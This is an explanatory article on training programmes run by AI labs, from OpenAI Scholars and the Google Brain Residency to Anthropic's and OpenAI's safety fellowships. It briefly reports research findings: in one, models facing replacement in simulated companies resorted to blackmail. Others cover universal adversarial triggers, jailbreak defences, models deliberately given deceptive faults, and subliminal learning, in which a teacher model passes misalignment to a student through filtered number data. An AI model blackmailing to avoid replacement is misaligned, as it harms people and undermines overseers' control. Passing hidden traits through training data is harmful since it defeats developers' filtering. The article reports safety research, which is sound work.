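# Training programmes run by AI labs, from OpenAI Scholars to safety fellowships, and the workforce for safe AI

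## What the programmes are and what they are meant to achieve

AI labs are companies that develop general AI models at or near the state of the art, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since the mid-2010s, these labs and a few other technology companies have paid outsiders to learn machine learning (building systems that learn tasks from data) or to do research under company staff. Most of the programmes last between three months and a year. Participants, called scholars, fellows or residents, come from many backgrounds, including physics, neuroscience and software engineering. Similar titles can come with different terms. An OpenAI Fellow in 2018 worked in one of the lab's research teams, while an OpenAI Safety Fellow in 2026 has no access to the lab's internal systems.

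Labs also run mass programmes to spread the use of AI rather than train researchers. OpenAI Academy teaches the general public to work with AI tools. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits* that Anthropic's Claude Corps will place 1,000 people in non-profits for a year at $85,000 each.

### Why labs began to train people themselves

In the early 2010s, deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) went from a university specialty to something large companies wanted in their products. People normally entered research through a PhD, which takes about five years, and few university groups taught the subject, so the supply of new PhDs could not keep up with demand that rose within two or three years. A company could bid for the few people who already had the training, or find able people in neighbouring fields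 and teach them the rest.

*Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017) describes a 12-month post at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, which has since merged into Google DeepMind. Google launched the programme in October 2015, and the first residents arrived in June 2016. That class had 27 residents (Google, 2018). Some were new graduates, with qualifications from bachelor's degrees to doctorates, in computer science, physics, mathematics, biology or neuroscience, and others had spent years in industry. Within seven months they had submitted 21 papers to machine-learning conferences. By the end of the year they had published more than 30, according to Metz and Liu (2017), who were residents themselves, in *The Google Brain Residency Program*. Many of the class stayed at Google Brain as full-time employees. Others left for PhD programmes at Stanford, Berkeley,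 Oxford and elsewhere, so for some people the residency was a way into a doctorate rather than a substitute for one.

These are Google's own figures, with no comparison group, and the people Google picked would presumably have done well elsewhere too. Still, the results were good enough for the company to take 35 people in the second year and, by 2018, to open the scheme to research teams well beyond Google Brain. Other companies soon copied the scheme. *Introducing the Uber AI Residency* (Ghahramani, Urtasun and Spaeth, 2018) announced a one-year research training programme at Uber in February 2018. When OpenAI opened its Scholars programme a month later, it could already refer applicants to several residencies at other companies.

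The shortage continued past the end of the decade, and experienced people became more expensive to hire. Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, cites estimates that only about 2,000 people worldwide can advance research on large language models. She does not give a source for the figure, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. She also relays reports that Meta offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of more than $100 million. OpenAI took around 30 residents a year and paid each about $105,000 for six months, an annual rate of $210,000. A full year's intake therefore cost a little over $3 million in salaries, roughly a thirtieth of one such bonus. Computing and the time of mentors (the experienced researchers who supervise participants) add to that cost, but the gap is wide enough to explain the labs' interest in training programmes.

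In 2026, however, Anthropic opened a residency that pays professors, technical founders and senior engineers at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and they need not know any machine learning. Anthropic reasons that as models improve, the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing becomes more valuable in AI research, and that senior people in other quantitative fields often have this ability already. On this view, judgement is scarce, and a lab may have to pay senior salaries for it even when it provides the technical training itself.

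### Four forms

The programmes that ask the least commitment pay people a stipend to study, and OpenAI Scholars (2018 to 2021) is the standard example. OpenAI (2018) offered people from underrepresented groups $7,500 a month for three months of full-time study of deep learning. A group is underrepresented if its share of a field is smaller than its share of the population, though each programme has decided for itself which groups qualify. OpenAI funded the scholars but did not employ them. In return, each scholar wrote a weekly blog post about what they had learned and completed an open-source project designed with a mentor.

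*OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) describes a six-month apprenticeship inside the lab. Fellows spent the first two months working through a curriculum, learning about the lab's projects and writing a research proposal. They spent the other four carrying out that proposal within a research team, with a mentor's guidance, and were expected to have completed the project by the end. The project was the fellow's own idea, although two months among OpenAI's researchers must have shaped it. OpenAI took applications through its jobs page and paid at the level of a selective software internship in the San Francisco Bay Area. That makes it the employer in practice, though Schiavo and colleagues describe the apprenticeship only as "compensated". OpenAI looked for interns who were finishing a degree and already had a strong scientific record, whereas the fellowship was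 for people who wanted to move from one specialty to another. It gave priority to applicants who could join full-time afterwards.

A salaried resident is clearly the lab's employee. OpenAI replaced its Scholars and Fellows programmes with a Residency, whose first class began in April 2022. It paid residents a full salary and had them work on its teams' existing projects instead of following a curriculum, so the team's work largely determines what a resident does. Residents are expected to do six months of useful work rather than produce a paper, and the lab then decides whether to offer them a permanent job. Other residencies have given residents more choice. Ryan Dahl, a programmer in Google Brain's first class, recounts in *Google Brain Residency* that he spent his year pursuing his own goal of restoring grainy old films to high resolution. Anthropic's new residency falls somewhere between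 the two, as the lab's researchers outline problems and then match them to residents.

Participants in a fellowship for external researchers remain formally outside the lab. When Anthropic announced the pilot of its Fellows Program in December 2024, it said that fellows would not be its employees. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who pick one and develop it with the mentor. Anthropic expects fellows to produce something public, usually a paper. OpenAI (2026) similarly asks its Safety Fellows to produce "a substantial research output", such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. They receive a stipend, a mentor and credits for using OpenAI's models through its public interface.

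Fellows' outsider status affects what they can study. In its posting for the mid-2026 cohorts, Anthropic expected fellows to work mainly with openly available models and public interfaces. Other researchers can repeat such work and build on it, and fellows can show it to any future employer. But fellows mostly cannot study a lab's unreleased models, where some of the most serious risks may first appear.

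### Three aims

The labs tend to give several reasons for these programmes at once. In its call for the second Scholars class, for instance, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to improve diversity in the field at large, and it also guaranteed every scholar an interview for a full-time job at OpenAI. Hiring for the lab, widening who enters AI and adding safety researchers depend on different steps, so they can fail for different reasons.

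To hire through a training programme, a lab finds someone with strong mathematics or programming who lacks only the machine learning, and whom its rivals are therefore not yet trying to hire. It teaches that person for some months and watches how they work for much longer than an interview allows. It then makes offers to those who do well, hoping they will accept and stay. In a recent Residency posting, OpenAI calls the goal a "talent discovery engine". The step most likely to fail is keeping people after they are hired. According to Lazarus, the Residency's manager said that every resident with a full-time offer had so far accepted it, but once residents are trained, Meta might want to hire them too.

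Some programmes aim to widen entry to the field. OpenAI observed in 2018 that existing residencies demanded some machine-learning experience and a long commitment, and that people with families or other obligations could not easily move to the Bay Area. A stipend gives such people time to study, remote work lets them stay at home, and a mentor stands in for the contacts they lack. They are meant to learn enough to get a job in AI, with any employer, and so make the field more diverse. OpenAI planned for six to ten scholars, too few to change the make-up of a whole field by themselves. That is probably why it had them write weekly blog posts about their studies, which it hoped would inspire others to follow. OpenAI also claimed that a more diverse field makes for AI that benefits everyone, but that claim needs separate evidence.

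The third chain concerns AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals nobody intended. Anthropic reasoned that many talented engineers and researchers were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. A programme gives them a mentor, an income and compute (the computing time that experiments need) so that they can complete a first project. The project is meant to lead to a paper and then a job in safety, so that more safety research gets done than otherwise would. This assumes that the field is short of trained people. MATS, an independent non-profit fellowship many of whose mentors work at AI labs, describes a "talent pipeline bottleneck" in security research and alignment, the part of safety research concerned with making systems pursue what their developers and users intend. If the shortage is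 instead in mentors or paid posts, training more people will do less good than the chain implies.

The aims also call for different admissions choices and measures of success. A lab that wants recruits should admit the strongest applicants, and OpenAI holds its residents to the technical standard of its permanent staff. A lab that wants to widen the field should favour people who would not otherwise enter it, and one of OpenAI's criteria for Scholars was whether the grant would let applicants achieve something they otherwise could not. A scholar who goes on to build diagnostic software at a hospital has helped to widen the field but has not met the lab's need for recruits.

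All six members of OpenAI's second class of Fellows joined the lab's technical staff (OpenAI, 2019), so the class succeeded completely as a hiring scheme. But the hiring rate does not measure whether the class helped underrepresented groups or added anyone to safety research. It would have been the same if all six Fellows had been men with physics degrees working on robot control.

Labs may also run these programmes for the sake of their reputations, though they do not announce this motive. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI publicised its Safety Fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two teams concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The sequence is suggestive but weak evidence about why the fellowship exists. OpenAI could have timed the post in response to the article, but the programme itself was almost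 certainly not a reaction to it, because a partner organisation, office space in Berkeley and a calendar of deadlines take more than a few hours to arrange.

### Safety research and capabilities research

Whether a programme adds safety researchers depends on what its participants work on. Some work instead on capabilities research, whose main aim is to make AI systems able to do more. In Google Brain's first class, for example, Barret Zoph, a resident, and Quoc Le, a Google researcher, developed a better way to build capable systems by training one neural network to design others. The designing network proposed a structure, and the researchers trained a network with that structure and measured how well it did. The score served as a reward that steered the next proposals. Dean and Phillips report that the method found a component for processing sequences that outperformed the LSTM, the design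 in wide use at the time.

One example of safety research is a project by Anthropic's fellows, who put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies where the models could read sensitive information and send email on their own. The fellows then confronted the models with the prospect of being replaced or with a conflict over goals. Anthropic reports that models from different labs resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. The experiment exposed a failure that developers can now test for and try to remove, and it did not make any model more capable.

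The distinction depends on purpose, which is not always clear from the method alone. Other Anthropic fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They wanted to measure how dangerous such agents have become, but a working agent of that kind can also be used to steal.

The word "fellowship" doesn't show whether a programme does safety research, either. In its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting, Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of models, seeks philosophers, economists, lawyers and others to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities" in their fields, starting in January 2027. These fellows get the lab's internal evaluation tools, but an outside firm formally employs them. A parallel scheme takes scientists and engineers, and the datasets and tests from its pilot class are already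 used in Claude's training, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. By the definition above, most of this work is capabilities research, although AI safety is one of the subjects Anthropic wants Claude to reason about better.

The original Fellows Program, which began with safety research alone, has broadened too. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that by June 2026 it had five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and economics and policy. All five were still open for the January 2027 cohort when the University of Southern California's engineering school advertised the programme to its students in September (USC Viterbi, 2026). Anthropic fellows can therefore no longer all be counted as new safety researchers.

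## How OpenAI Scholars worked and what replaced it

OpenAI ran the Scholars programme four times between 2018 and 2021. The first class had three months and planned their own studies, while the last had six months and a set curriculum. OpenAI encouraged the last class to finish an introductory deep learning course before they started. After that, OpenAI stopped paying people to study, and it now hires newcomers for six months through the Residency.

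### A Scholar's three months

The first eight scholars started in June 2018. They could work from home, and those who lived near OpenAI's San Francisco office could have a desk there. Besides the stipend, each scholar received $25,000 in credits for Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers over the internet. Each also had a mentor, in some cases from outside OpenAI, who held a video call with them for at least an hour a week, answered questions by chat and helped design a final project. Over thirteen weeks, the calls came to roughly a hundred hours for the whole class, so mentoring took little of any one researcher's time.

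The scholars planned the rest of the week themselves. Nadja Rhodes, a software engineer who had worked on machine learning for note-taking at Microsoft, describes this in *Advice on OpenAI Scholars* (2018). Each scholar began by writing a syllabus. Rhodes built hers around natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), others concentrated on reinforcement learning, and some surveyed deep learning as a whole. She tried to apply a new skill every week or week and a half, often by rebuilding programs from tutorials and running experiments. Nearly everyone in the class had planned to cover too much. Rhodes thinks this did little harm, since they could revise their plans as they went, but she felt pressed for time all summer.

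The scholars wrote weekly blog posts about what they had learned, which materials had helped and what still puzzled them. The early posts OpenAI picked out include one on attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh each word against those around it, and one on the k-nearest neighbours algorithm, which labels a new example by looking at the most similar old ones. Munashe Shumba, who had founded a small AI company just before the programme began, set out to explain deep-learning techniques without technical language. Holly Grimm, a software developer and painter, trained a program to play the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The posts were meant for other beginners, but Rhodes also counts the visibility they brought among the main benefits for the scholars, who had little or no public record in the field.

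All eight scholars finished a project and released it as open source. OpenAI invited them to present the results at a Demo Day in its offices on 20 September 2018, and anyone could register to attend. The scholars gave talks and took questions, and could then meet OpenAI's staff and other people in machine learning, some of whom were presumably hiring.

Rhodes had taken two online courses before the summer and found that they helped. She still had a great deal to learn, but she did not have to start from nothing. She advises future scholars to make full use of the mentor. She did not live in San Francisco, but she travelled to the office a couple of times to meet people in person. OpenAI's call for the second class said that past scholars had found having a desk at the office very valuable, and it gave preference to applicants who could be there in person. This preference was somewhat at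 odds with OpenAI's wish to reach people who could not move to the Bay Area.

Most of what Rhodes would do differently concerns engineering. She wrote no tests for her code, which bothered her as a professional programmer. Early in the summer she worried that she had too little data, so she did not set any aside as a test set, which is used to measure how a model performs on new material. By the time she needed a test set for her final project, which used commentary about music, she had worked with the data too much for any of it to be suitable, and she had no time to collect more. She would also have liked to build the final model in small steps, but getting a complete system to run took up the time she had.

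This is one person's account, written as friendly advice to applicants, so it is weak evidence of how the other seven scholars fared. The missing test set does point to a weakness of self-directed study, though. Rhodes knew about test sets and skipped hers because she was short of data. A supervisor who saw her work every day would probably have objected, but a mentor with an hour a week might not notice. Rhodes called the programme "quite unstructured" and thought OpenAI's researchers and engineers should do more to prepare scholars for the job market, but she considered the summer worthwhile overall.

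### Four classes and what they cost

OpenAI kept the same stipend for the second class and then raised it twice. It offered the 2020 class $8,500 a month for four months (OpenAI, 2019) and the class that finished in 2021 $10,000 a month for six months (OpenAI, 2020). The table shows the number of scholars who completed the programme, and that number multiplied by the stipend.

| Class | Dates | Monthly stipend | Scholars | Stipend per scholar | Stipends for the class | Help with finding a job |
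|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | June to August 2018 | $7,500 for 3 months | 8 | $22,500 | $180,000 | None promised |
| 2019 | February to May 2019 | $7,500 for 3 months | 8 | $22,500 | $180,000 | Guaranteed interview at OpenAI |
| 2020 | February to June 2020 | $8,500 for 4 months | 7 | $34,000 | $238,000 | None listed |
| 2021 | October 2020 to April 2021 | $10,000 for 6 months | 9 | $60,000 | $540,000 | Recruiting support and guidance |

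The stipends total about $1.14 million for 32 people. OpenAI spent somewhat more than that, because it also paid for staff time, events and, in the last class, a trip to one machine-learning conference for each scholar. It had announced eight places for 2020 and ten for 2021, so it may also have paid stipends to people who left early. Computing probably cost it little at first, because Amazon provided the credits for the first two classes and Microsoft for the third. In 2018 and 2019, the credits had a higher face value than the stipend.

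The stipend per scholar rose by a factor of 2.7 between the first class and the last, mostly because the programme doubled in length. The monthly rate went up by only a third. OpenAI could have put 24 people through a programme like the 2018 one for what it paid nine in 2021. Instead, it chose to give about the same number of people a longer and more thorough training. That makes sense if three months were too short, as Rhodes's account suggests, but it is an odd choice for a company whose stated goal was to change the field at large.

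The fourth class was also the first to have a set curriculum. OpenAI also encouraged applicants to know PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks. Scholars who learn the basics before they start can spend more of their six months on research, but they have to find time for that learning without a stipend. OpenAI's office was closed, so it planned to start the programme online.

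Only the 2019 class had the guaranteed interview. In March 2018 OpenAI had said only that it hoped some scholars would join the company. It added the guarantee in October 2018, then left it off the list of benefits a year later in the call for the 2020 class. OpenAI gave no reason. Eight interviews a year can't have been much of a burden, so that is unlikely to be why. The fourth class's "recruiting support and guidance" was for getting into machine learning generally. That is closer to what Rhodes had asked for, and it fits the aim of widening the field better than an interview with a single employer.

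OpenAI also seems never to have published a promised case study of the programme, which was meant to help other organisations set up something similar. It made the promise when it introduced the first class and again when that class finished, but did not mention the case study in its calls for the next three classes. A company thinking of copying Scholars would want to know how many hours the mentors spent, what the scholars had trouble with and what OpenAI would have done differently. Rhodes's blog post covers some of this from one scholar's side.

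### What the scholars worked on

The first two classes worked on a wide range of projects. In 2018 Ifu Aniemeka built a network for intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects move and fall, and Grimm built one that dealt with the composition of artworks. In 2019 Jonathan Michaux worked on robots that receive a reward only when they complete a task. A robot that tries random movements will hardly ever complete one, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Michaux used intrinsic motivation, which gives the robot an additional reward, for instance for reaching unfamiliar situations. Others in his class worked on reasoning in language models and, according to OpenAI, on using reinforcement learning to detect the sentiment of a text.

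OpenAI published the title of every project from the 2020 class. Kata Slama tried to predict epileptic seizures from brain recordings. Andre Carrera translated plain English into GraphQL, a language that programs use to request data. Cathy Yeh worked on credit assignment, the problem of identifying which earlier actions led to a much later reward. Kamal Ndousse studied whether artificial agents that share an environment can learn from one another. Alethea Power studied how GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, represents grammar.

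The remaining two projects of that year bear on safety. Pamela Mishkin studied short pieces of text that make a language model misbehave when added to any other text. *Universal adversarial triggers* (2020) compares them to pulling an older sister's hair, which enrages any older sister, whereas insulting a particular author enrages only some. Someone who finds such a trigger can attack a model without tailoring the attack to each input, so developers need to know whether their models have them. Mishkin had originally wanted to give language models a sense of humour. She wrote in *Getting Started @OpenAI* (2020) that she suspected jokes and deliberate disinformation depart from normal language in similar ways. Her change of topic suggests that scholars had a good deal of freedom to revise their plans.

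Jorge Orbay tried to measure how interpretable a model is, meaning how well a person can understand what goes on inside it. He used agents that play CoinRun, a simple video game with code from Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, in which a character has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the end of the level. The agent gets a fixed reward only for reaching the coin, and it dies if it hits an obstacle. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can produce as many as they like and control how many an agent sees in training. OpenAI had trained eight agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, to find out how much variety an agent needs before it can handle levels it has never seen.

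The connection with interpretability is less obvious. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of agents that play the same game, tests the hypothesis that an agent becomes easier to interpret when its training environment is more varied. An agent that has seen only a few levels can memorise them, and what it has memorised may make no sense to a person. An agent trained on many levels has to recognise coins and hazards. *Understanding RL Vision* also tests its interpretations by editing an agent's network by hand to blind it to particular hazards, then checking whether those hazards kill it more often. Methods like this matter for safety because they could let developers find out what a system responds to before they rely on it.

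OpenAI (2021) lists AI safety among the last class's topics, along with summarization from human feedback, in which people compare summaries and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. That is an alignment method, though it also improves the product. Other scholars studied scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more data, computing power or size. One of them measured how well training carries over between English and three other languages. This is capabilities research, and it is useful when good data is scarce.

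One project from that class is harder to categorise. *Feedback loops in opinion formation* (January 2021) describes a scholar's plan to model how opinions spread through a population and how recommendation systems affect that spread. Such simulations can behave in many ways that real people never do, so the scholar hoped to find regularities in real data to check the model against. By April the work had turned into experiments on training models on their own outputs, which *OpenAI Scholars Project* (2021) describes alongside an unfinished literature review. A model that learns from text written by models may drift in ways nobody intended, and whether the project counts as safety research depends on how much harm one expects from that drift.

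On a strict count, about four of the 32 projects concerned safety, two in 2020 and two in 2021. A generous count would add the work on opinions, Power's study of grammar and a 2019 project in which Janet Brown visualised the inner workings of image-generating networks, for a total of seven. The count is rough because OpenAI published less detail about the first two classes, but none of the subjects it named for 2018 was about safety. Scholars was meant to bring new people into machine learning, so having few safety projects was not a failing, but it does mean the programme should not count as an early safety fellowship.

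### The Fellows and their curriculum

While the first scholars were studying at home, OpenAI had six Fellows in its office. The Fellows were also new to machine learning, but Schiavo and colleagues expected them to show past projects or substantial self-study. A new Fellow could be a theoretical physicist who had not worked on neural networks before. When the first class finished, OpenAI (2018) wrote that each Fellow had gone from beginner to "core OpenAI contributor" in six months. That claim is easier to believe about people with this kind of background than about beginners in general.

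All six had written or contributed to papers. Sam McCandlish studied the trade-off between how much experience a system needs and how long it takes to train. Engineers can shorten training by having many computers gather experience in parallel, but past a certain point the extra experience is largely wasted. McCandlish found that the trade-off is predictable, so a lab can work out in advance how much hardware is worth using. Yilun Du worked on energy-based models, which give every possible image a score and produce new images by searching for ones with a good score. OpenAI reports his finding that, with some tricks to keep training stable, these models produced much better images than other models of a similar kind. Both projects are capabilities research and much closer to OpenAI's main work than most of the scholars' projects.

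OpenAI also put part of the Fellows' introductory curriculum online as *Spinning Up in Deep RL* ("RL" is reinforcement learning), a set of example code, exercises, documentation and tutorials. The Fellows programme took about six people at a time, while anyone with a computer could work through *Spinning Up*, so it may well have taught more people than the programme, although it came without a mentor or a salary. It was released too late to help the first scholars, who had already finished and had to write their own syllabuses.

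The second class of Fellows included people from classical music, statistics and mathematics. OpenAI scheduled a third class from February to August 2019 and was recruiting for another to start that July. Christine Payne, a pianist with a physics degree who had studied neuroscience and medicine, went through both programmes, first as a Scholar in the summer of 2018 and then as a Fellow.

By 2020 the two programmes were also supplying mentors. Payne supervised Power's project on grammar. Karl Cobbe, first author of CoinRun and a member of the first class of Fellows, supervised Orbay, and Johannes Otterbach from the same class supervised Slama. Former trainees therefore mentored three of that year's seven scholars, at most two years after being trainees themselves. If the supply of experienced mentors limits how many people a lab can train, this is encouraging, although it depends on the lab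 keeping the people it has trained.

### Why OpenAI merged the two

OpenAI gave several reasons for folding both programmes into the Residency. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said that many talented people wanted to contribute to AI but had no easy way in, and that the Residency would teach them the most important practical skills, hands-on and as quickly as possible. Someone who has to learn quickly how a lab works will probably learn more from a live project than from a curriculum. OpenAI also wanted to consider a broader range of candidates. It offered help with visas and relocation, whereas scholars had needed permission to work in the United States before they applied. Finally, it noted that the older programmes had been a good source of staff.

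Jacqueline Hehir, who runs the Residency, gave a fuller explanation at a 2024 information session, which OpenAI (2025) published as a recording and transcript. She said OpenAI did not want its research staff to become an "echo chamber" of people classically trained in machine learning. According to Hehir, the Fellows had come from neighbouring sciences and the Scholars had been people "actively pursuing PhDs or higher degree programs", and OpenAI concluded it should draw on both groups.

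Hehir's description of Scholars is wrong. In 2018 OpenAI restricted the programme to underrepresented groups, invited applicants with any level of experience, and called it a "common myth" that one needs a PhD to work in AI. It presented the first class as a group of experienced software developers. From 2020 it asked for two years of software engineering and wanted scholars full-time, which would have suited few doctoral students. Her mistake was probably innocent. She had been at OpenAI for almost three years when she spoke, so she probably arrived after the last class had finished in April 2021. But her description leaves out what set Scholars apart and makes the merger look like a simple combination of two pools of academics.

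The Residency resembles the Fellows programme much more than Scholars, so it would be fairer to say that OpenAI expanded Fellows and closed Scholars. Residents work in the office as part of a research team, many have already had research careers in other sciences, and OpenAI wants them to stay. OpenAI kept Scholars' openness to people without a degree, but dropped the months of protected study, the remote work, the weekly blog and the places reserved for underrepresented groups.

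### How the Residency works

A resident joins a team and works closely with a mentor for the first 60 to 90 days, starting with a small project. The resident then moves on to the main project, which Hehir describes as critical to the company's work, unlike the side tasks a lab might give an intern. At this stage the mentor no longer assigns tasks but helps the resident avoid dead ends. Residents give presentations at the halfway point and at the end. They don't compete for a fixed number of jobs, since OpenAI can hire any resident who does well.

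At the same session, Hart Andrin, who did statistical research at hedge funds before his residency, described a project he thought typical. He could not discuss his own, so he chose one his team had since published as *Let's Verify Step by Step*, though he had not worked on it himself. A language model solves a mathematics problem step by step, and a second model learns to judge whether each step is correct. The first model then produces many solutions, and the researchers keep the one the second model rates highest. A resident on such a project would collect the data, train the judging model, work out why the results fell short of expectations and design the next version.

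Andrin's main lesson was to get unstuck quickly. Many people change OpenAI's code at the same time, so things often break, and a newcomer can lose days or weeks waiting for a repair. He learned to find the person who had made the change and have them explain it. Rhodes worked alone on her own code in 2018, so she had no chance to learn this, and it is the sort of industry practice she felt Scholars lacked.

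Residents get more practical experience than scholars did, but their work is less open. Anyone could read about a scholar's mistakes week by week and download the finished code, so we know what most scholars worked on. A resident's work belongs to the lab and may never become public, so other newcomers learn little from it and outsiders cannot tell how much of it concerns safety.

Residents earn far more than scholars did. Lazarus reported that they receive $105,000 for six months, the same rate Hehir quoted in 2024, while a scholar received $60,000 in 2021. Residents also get health insurance, a pension plan and help with moving costs. Salaries for about 30 residents a year total nearly three times the stipends OpenAI paid to all four classes of Scholars. The difference is easier to justify because residents' projects are supposed to be directly useful to OpenAI, which scholars' projects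 were not.

OpenAI has adjusted the residency's design since 2022. The programme started with separate tracks for software engineers and researchers, but by 2024 Hehir described only a research residency, though one that involved a great deal of programming. OpenAI has also stopped using classes with a common starting date. Hehir said that fixed dates had limited both the candidates OpenAI could recruit and the teams that could take them, so residents now start when a team needs them, usually within 60 to 100 days of the advertisement. There are between 10 and 20 residents at any time, which fits the figure of 30 a year.

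The prospect of a permanent job has become less definite. In August 2025 OpenAI said on its website that it makes full-time offers to residents who perform well. That December it advertised the next round in *Residency 2026* (2025), with a salary of $18,300 a month (about $110,000 over six months) plus equity. It said there that it may consider "some" residents for full-time roles, depending on their performance and the needs of the business. This may just be careful legal wording. Read literally, though, it means that a resident can do well and still have to leave, which matters to anyone who has to give up a job or an academic post to take part.

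Interviews for that round began in January 2026 at the earliest, and OpenAI had stopped taking applications by April. In late July, the grant search service Granted AI found no open round. OpenAI does not appear to have announced one for 2027 since then, but it has not said that the Residency is over. In *AI Researcher residency at OpenAI*, a thread on the company's forum, a user quoting its website reports that OpenAI opens places on a rolling basis as its needs change, so a gap of several months is normal. As of October 2026, the programme is most likely between rounds. Starting dates are flexible, so some of the people hired this year may still be partway through their six months.

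OpenAI wants its residents to contribute to "frontier AI research" and does not mention safety as a separate track. Some residents do end up working on safety. Dan Mossing, a neuroscientist who came through the programme, leads OpenAI's interpretability team, according to MATS. But a resident's subject depends on which team has a place. Outsiders who want to be sure of working on safety have had a separate route since April 2026, when OpenAI opened applications for its Safety Fellowship.

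## How the safety research fellowships work

In the year before Anthropic announced the pilot of its Fellows Program, its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and several of its staff had first worked with the company in that way. The programme gave this practice a timetable, a stipend and a research budget. OpenAI announced a similar fellowship sixteen months after Anthropic's announcement, and MATS is older than both programmes.

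### From a mentor's pitch to a paper

A fellow first chooses a project. Anthropic planned to match the first cohort with mentors and projects in March 2025 and to have them working by the middle of that month, so those fellows had about two weeks at most to choose. They could decide that quickly because the mentors supplied the ideas. Mentors usually know which questions are still open, which of those fit into a few months and which ones another team is about to answer, and newcomers to safety research rarely do. The drawback is that Anthropic in effect decides which projects are on offer. A fellow who thinks the company is neglecting some risk would have to persuade a mentor to supervise work on it.

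The pilot covered five main research areas. Scalable oversight is about keeping models honest and helpful once they are better than people at a task and people can no longer easily check their work. Robustness and control research aims to develop safeguards that hold up in unfamiliar situations or against someone trying to break them. In work on "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, researchers deliberately give a model a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, to study how the fault arises. The fourth area was interpretability. The fifth, AI welfare, is the study of whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally. It counts as safety research only in a loose sense, because it concerns harm to AI systems rather than harm by them. Anthropic has since added security.

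Fellows then work full-time on the project. For the pilot, Anthropic promised weekly research meetings and discussion over Slack, a chat service. The promised contact is hardly more than OpenAI's scholars had in 2018, but a fellow's mentor proposed the project and presumably wants to know the answer, whereas a scholar's mentor was helping with somebody else's idea. Fellows don't sit in Anthropic's offices, but those who live nearby can work alongside each other in shared workspaces in London and Berkeley, the latter run by Constellation, a non-profit research centre. Mentors visit both.

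Most fellowships end with a paper. Anthropic wanted every fellow in the pilot to be first author, or joint first author, of a paper on AI safety. In its posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. A later posting gives that figure for only "one of our earlier cohorts". According to Anthropic's current announcement, more than 65% of all fellows have published work from their fellowship. The two percentages measure different things, since a fellow can write a paper that is never published, and fellows from the latest cohorts may still be writing. Even so, 65% is the safer figure to quote for the whole programme.

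Some of the output is software. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, built and released a tool that draws a partial graph of the steps a language model took to reach an answer. A user can test a guess about the graph by changing the value of one internal feature and checking whether the answer changes as expected. Another fellow worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The fellow's method uses a handful of examples of a new jailbreak to block the whole class it belongs to. Anthropic says the method became a key component of its safeguards for deploying models with more dangerous capabilities.

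### How the terms have changed

The pilot was for 10 to 15 fellows. Anthropic now gives only a running total of more than 200 people since early 2025, not the size of each cohort, so later cohorts must have been much larger or very frequent. Anthropic named 14 potential mentors for the pilot, about one for each fellow. For mid-2026 it named 15 "amongst others", so outsiders can't tell whether fellows still get as much of a mentor's attention.

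Anthropic also cut the fellowship from six months to four, with a possible extension, and raised the research budget from about $10,000 to about $15,000 per fellow per month. Because the fellowship was shorter, the total per fellow stayed at roughly $60,000. The pilot's budget was a common pool that covered both compute and other research costs, such as paying people to rate a model's answers. In 2026 the $15,000 was for compute alone, and other expenses were funded separately.

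The stipend rose more steeply. Fellows in the pilot received $2,100 a week, and those who started in May and July 2026 received $3,850, equivalent to about $200,000 a year. For January 2027, Anthropic advertises $4,615 a week in its economics and policy track. If the safety track pays the same, a fellow will earn about $20,000 a month, slightly more than the salary OpenAI last advertised for its residents, though residents also get equity. British fellows have also caught up, since the rate in pounds rose by almost half between the mid-2026 posting and the January one, while the rate in dollars rose by a fifth.

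### The subliminal learning study

*Subliminal Learning*, one of the programme's first and best-known papers, appeared in July 2025, about four months after the first cohort was due to start. Alex Cloud and Minh Le led the work, with mentors including Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans. They found that a language model can pass a preference to another model through data unrelated to it.

The experiment uses two copies of the same model. The researchers instruct one copy, the teacher, to love an animal, for example by telling it that it thinks about cats all the time. They then ask it for something unrelated, such as continuing a list of random three-digit numbers, and keep only the replies that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune the other copy, the student, by continuing its training on these replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but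 when asked for its favourite animal, it names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

In Anthropic's example, a teacher model's preference for owls passes to the student model. Anthropic also reports that misalignment passes from teacher to student in the same way, that the effect persists despite rigorous filtering of the data, and that it occurs only if both models started from the same trained network, or base model.

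If the number lists contained a general code for owls, a student built on a different base should pick it up too. It doesn't, so the signal must depend on the particular network. Zur and colleagues hypothesise that a network's outputs are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one word or number also raises the probability of others unrelated in meaning. An instruction to love owls would then slightly change which numbers the teacher tends to produce, and training a copy on those numbers would push it back towards owls. A different network would have different entanglements. Schrodi and colleagues found that the signal is at the points in a list where the teacher picks a number that the student would not have picked. When they left those points out of the training, the effect disappeared.

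Developers often train one model on text that another has written, after filtering out what they don't want. The study suggests that when the two models share a base model, training on a misaligned model's outputs is unsafe even if developers keep only the harmless ones.

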